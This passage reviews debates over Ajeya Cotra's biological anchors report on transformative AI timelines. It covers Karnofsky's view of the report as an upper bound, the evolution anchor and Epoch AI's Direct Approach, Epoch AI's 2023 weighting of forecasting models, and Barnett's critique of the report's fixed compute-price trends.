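Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's report but still finds it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he expects narrow AI products to attract money and data, become broader, and eventually automate enough of science to be transformative, without any single enormous training run. He contrasts the report with climate models, which try to include every major factor and arrive at a best guess. The report leaves out factors that he calls "almost certain to be significant", such as how hard it is to set up a training process for the most important tasks.

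Kokotajlo uses the same comparison to praise the report. He is describing a framework that other people can extend, while Karnofsky is describing the published forecast, so they disagree less than it seems.

On Cotra's projections, a project could afford by 2060 to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI (TAI) had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers it here because he thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect TAI.

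| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

An upper bound on compute can support only the lower ends of these ranges. If 1e34 FLOP is certainly enough, TAI should be possible by the time that much compute is affordable, but it might be possible much earlier. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 rests on other arguments, such as the time needed to build training environments and his view that a completely new approach was unlikely within 15 years. This ceiling has also held up worst, since updated growth rates point to about 2030.

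Two upper bounds on the requirement can be combined by taking the smaller one, even if the arguments for them share inputs. Correlation between their errors affects only the confidence in the result. If each bound has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is between 80% and 90%, depending on how their errors are correlated.

The bounds do have to be valid, though. If the two methods in the example were both noisy measurements of the same bound, always taking the lower figure would favour whichever method erred downwards. With independent errors of 4 and 3, the result would be two orders of magnitude too low on average. The lower figure is right if the methods describe different routes to TAI and either would work. One reader of Roodman's review suggested taking the earliest date when any one of several thresholds is enough, and the latest when all are necessary. Cotra's mixture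 does neither, because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis is right.

The argument for treating the evolution anchor as an upper bound is that engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. That inefficiency is a good reason not to use 1e41 FLOP as an estimate, but it makes the figure more believable as an upper bound.

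Cotra doesn't treat the evolution anchor's median of 1e41 FLOP as a firm limit. She gives 10% probability to requirements beyond the evolution anchor, and about half of the anchor's own 10% lies above its median, so she puts at least 15% on needing more than that much.

The calculation counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not what it would take to simulate their environment. Cotra assumes that running the model takes far more computation than running its environment. This is clearly true for text, but she is less sure about rich simulated worlds. One commenter calculated that all the nervous systems together compute about 1e25 FLOP per second, so an environment using 4e24 would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, 4e24 FLOP per second is about 1e10 per square metre, enough to give every patch of ten metres by ten the power of a high-end graphics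 card.

But there are about 1e21 tiny animals, and giving each its own detailed environment would add about seven orders of magnitude, bringing the total to 1e48, though the commenter doubted that the worms needed this. Another participant objected that algorithms for simulating environments may not improve as fast as machine learning does, so the computation the anchor requires might not fall as fast as Cotra assumes. A rerun of evolution might also take decades however much hardware was available, because parts of it have to happen in sequence. The anchor is a reasonable soft bound on computation but a much weaker bound on the date.

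The Direct Approach is in principle an upper bound because, as Sempere notes, writing like an expert is sufficient but not necessary for matching one. But Epoch AI is confident in the bound only for a given set of inputs.

The median text length in Epoch AI's staff poll was about 21,000 tokens, which gives a bound of about 1e35 FLOP with a slowdown of 53. At 142,000 tokens, which has a 15% chance of being too short according to the poll, the bound rises to about 2e40 FLOP, the same as Ahuja and Schmidt's revised figure for evolution. Taking both polled distributions at face value, about a fifth of the possible bounds lie above 1e41 FLOP. So if the evolution anchor is valid, it removes only the top fifth of the Direct Approach's range.

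The Direct Approach usually gives the tighter upper bound, while the evolution anchor depends on fewer guesses about human readers. Combining them makes very large requirements less likely. It gives no reason to think that TAI needs as much as 1e31 or 1e35 FLOP, because neither method sets a lower bound.

### How published reviews weight the methods

The most systematic weighting comes from a literature review that Epoch AI published in January 2023. Eight staff members divided their trust among five models that produce a date:

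- Cotra's biological anchors.
- Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which treat past AI research as a series of failed attempts and ask how likely the next one is to succeed.
- A model based on phase transitions, which estimates when the world economy will next shift to a faster mode of growth.
- A model that estimates what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found.
- A forecast of when people will be able to scan and simulate a whole human brain.

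| Model | Average weight | Range across staff | TAI by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 14–83% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 8–50% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 4–29% | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights | 3% | 0–15% | 8% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 0–7% | 25% | 2064 |

The weighted mixture gives a 27% probability by 2050 and a median of 2089. Half the weight went to a model with a median of 2052, but the rest went mostly to models that give a large chance of waiting centuries. Using each staff member's own weights instead gives probabilities by 2050 that range from about 16% to 41%.

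Epoch AI averaged these models linearly because each starts from different assumptions, and a model's weight represents the chance that its assumptions are right. Cotra reasoned the same way. For forecasts by people, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of the odds, which is a logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no question, because each forecaster has already tried to take everything into account. The two rules can give noticeably different results. For example, an equally weighted linear average of 47% and 11% is 29%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 25%. Epoch AI warns that its totals depend even more on the choice of rule than on the weights.

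The pool of human forecasts had a median of 2045. The team gave 40% of the weight to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, 23% to the forecasting site Metaculus, 17% to Cotra's personal forecast and 12% to Karnofsky's. The last two draw on the biological anchors report, so combining the human pool with the model average would count the report at least twice. One reader of the review thought the problem was wider, with most of the forecasts coming out of an echo chamber, and so gave more weight to semi-informative priors.

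None of the five models extrapolates language models' loss, and Barnett and Besiroglu's paper came out a month after the review. The published weights therefore compare Cotra's report with methods based on historical base rates, and don't show how to weigh brain-based estimates against estimates from scaling laws. Epoch AI's later interactive model doesn't combine the two kinds of estimate either, since its compute requirement comes entirely from the Direct Approach and adjustments to it.

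Many people outside Epoch AI also relied informally on Cotra's report. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey by Clarke and McCaffary in which it was the second most common source that people deferred to on AI timelines, after their own "inside view". They add that most people probably deferred to its rough message rather than its exact numbers.

### How much the report should narrow a forecast

A year before the Direct Approach, Barnett (2022) argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra's report should change people's uncertainty very little. He called it the most useful report on the subject that he had seen but, like Hobbhahn, objected to its fixed values for the trends that turn compute into dates. The final forecast leaves out uncertainty about those trends, so the true range is wider than the published one.

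Before 2020, Barnett had thought that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away. Cotra's range is hardly narrower, with a 10% chance by 2031 and 22% left for dates after 2100. Someone who spread their belief evenly over 10 to 100 years on a logarithmic scale would have a median of 32 years. Counted from 2020, that is 2052, which is also Cotra's median. The report does give reasons to doubt that AI will take centuries, as Barnett agreed, but few of the people he talked to believed that it would.

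Barnett also thought the dates were too early. Cotra assumes the price of compute will halve every two and a half years for five decades, but over the previous ten years it had halved about every three and a half. Barnett put the chance of a lasting return to a faster trend at about 20%. He therefore rejected Karnofsky's picture of a century that ends with more than enough compute, since under Cotra's own conservative settings nobody would come close to having enough compute to rerun evolution by 2100.

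One reply accepted Barnett's main point but drew the opposite practical conclusion. It argued that extra uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so he should have raised his probability of TAI by 2030. The probability of early dates depends heavily on the inputs. Cotra's estimated chance of TAI by 2036 is 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones.

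Events have supported the reply. Barnett was right that giving single numbers left out a great deal of uncertainty. But the least accurate of them, the rate of algorithmic progress, was too low, although he had suggested that forecasters might need to be more conservative about it.

A commenter in the 2026 debate over the report would not have published a median. In 2015 the commenter had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. The commenter persuaded the company to publish a flowchart of possible developments instead. A flowchart would have spared Cotra's readers a misleading date, but it would also have left Crox with no growth rates to check, and forecasters learned from that check which input was wrong.
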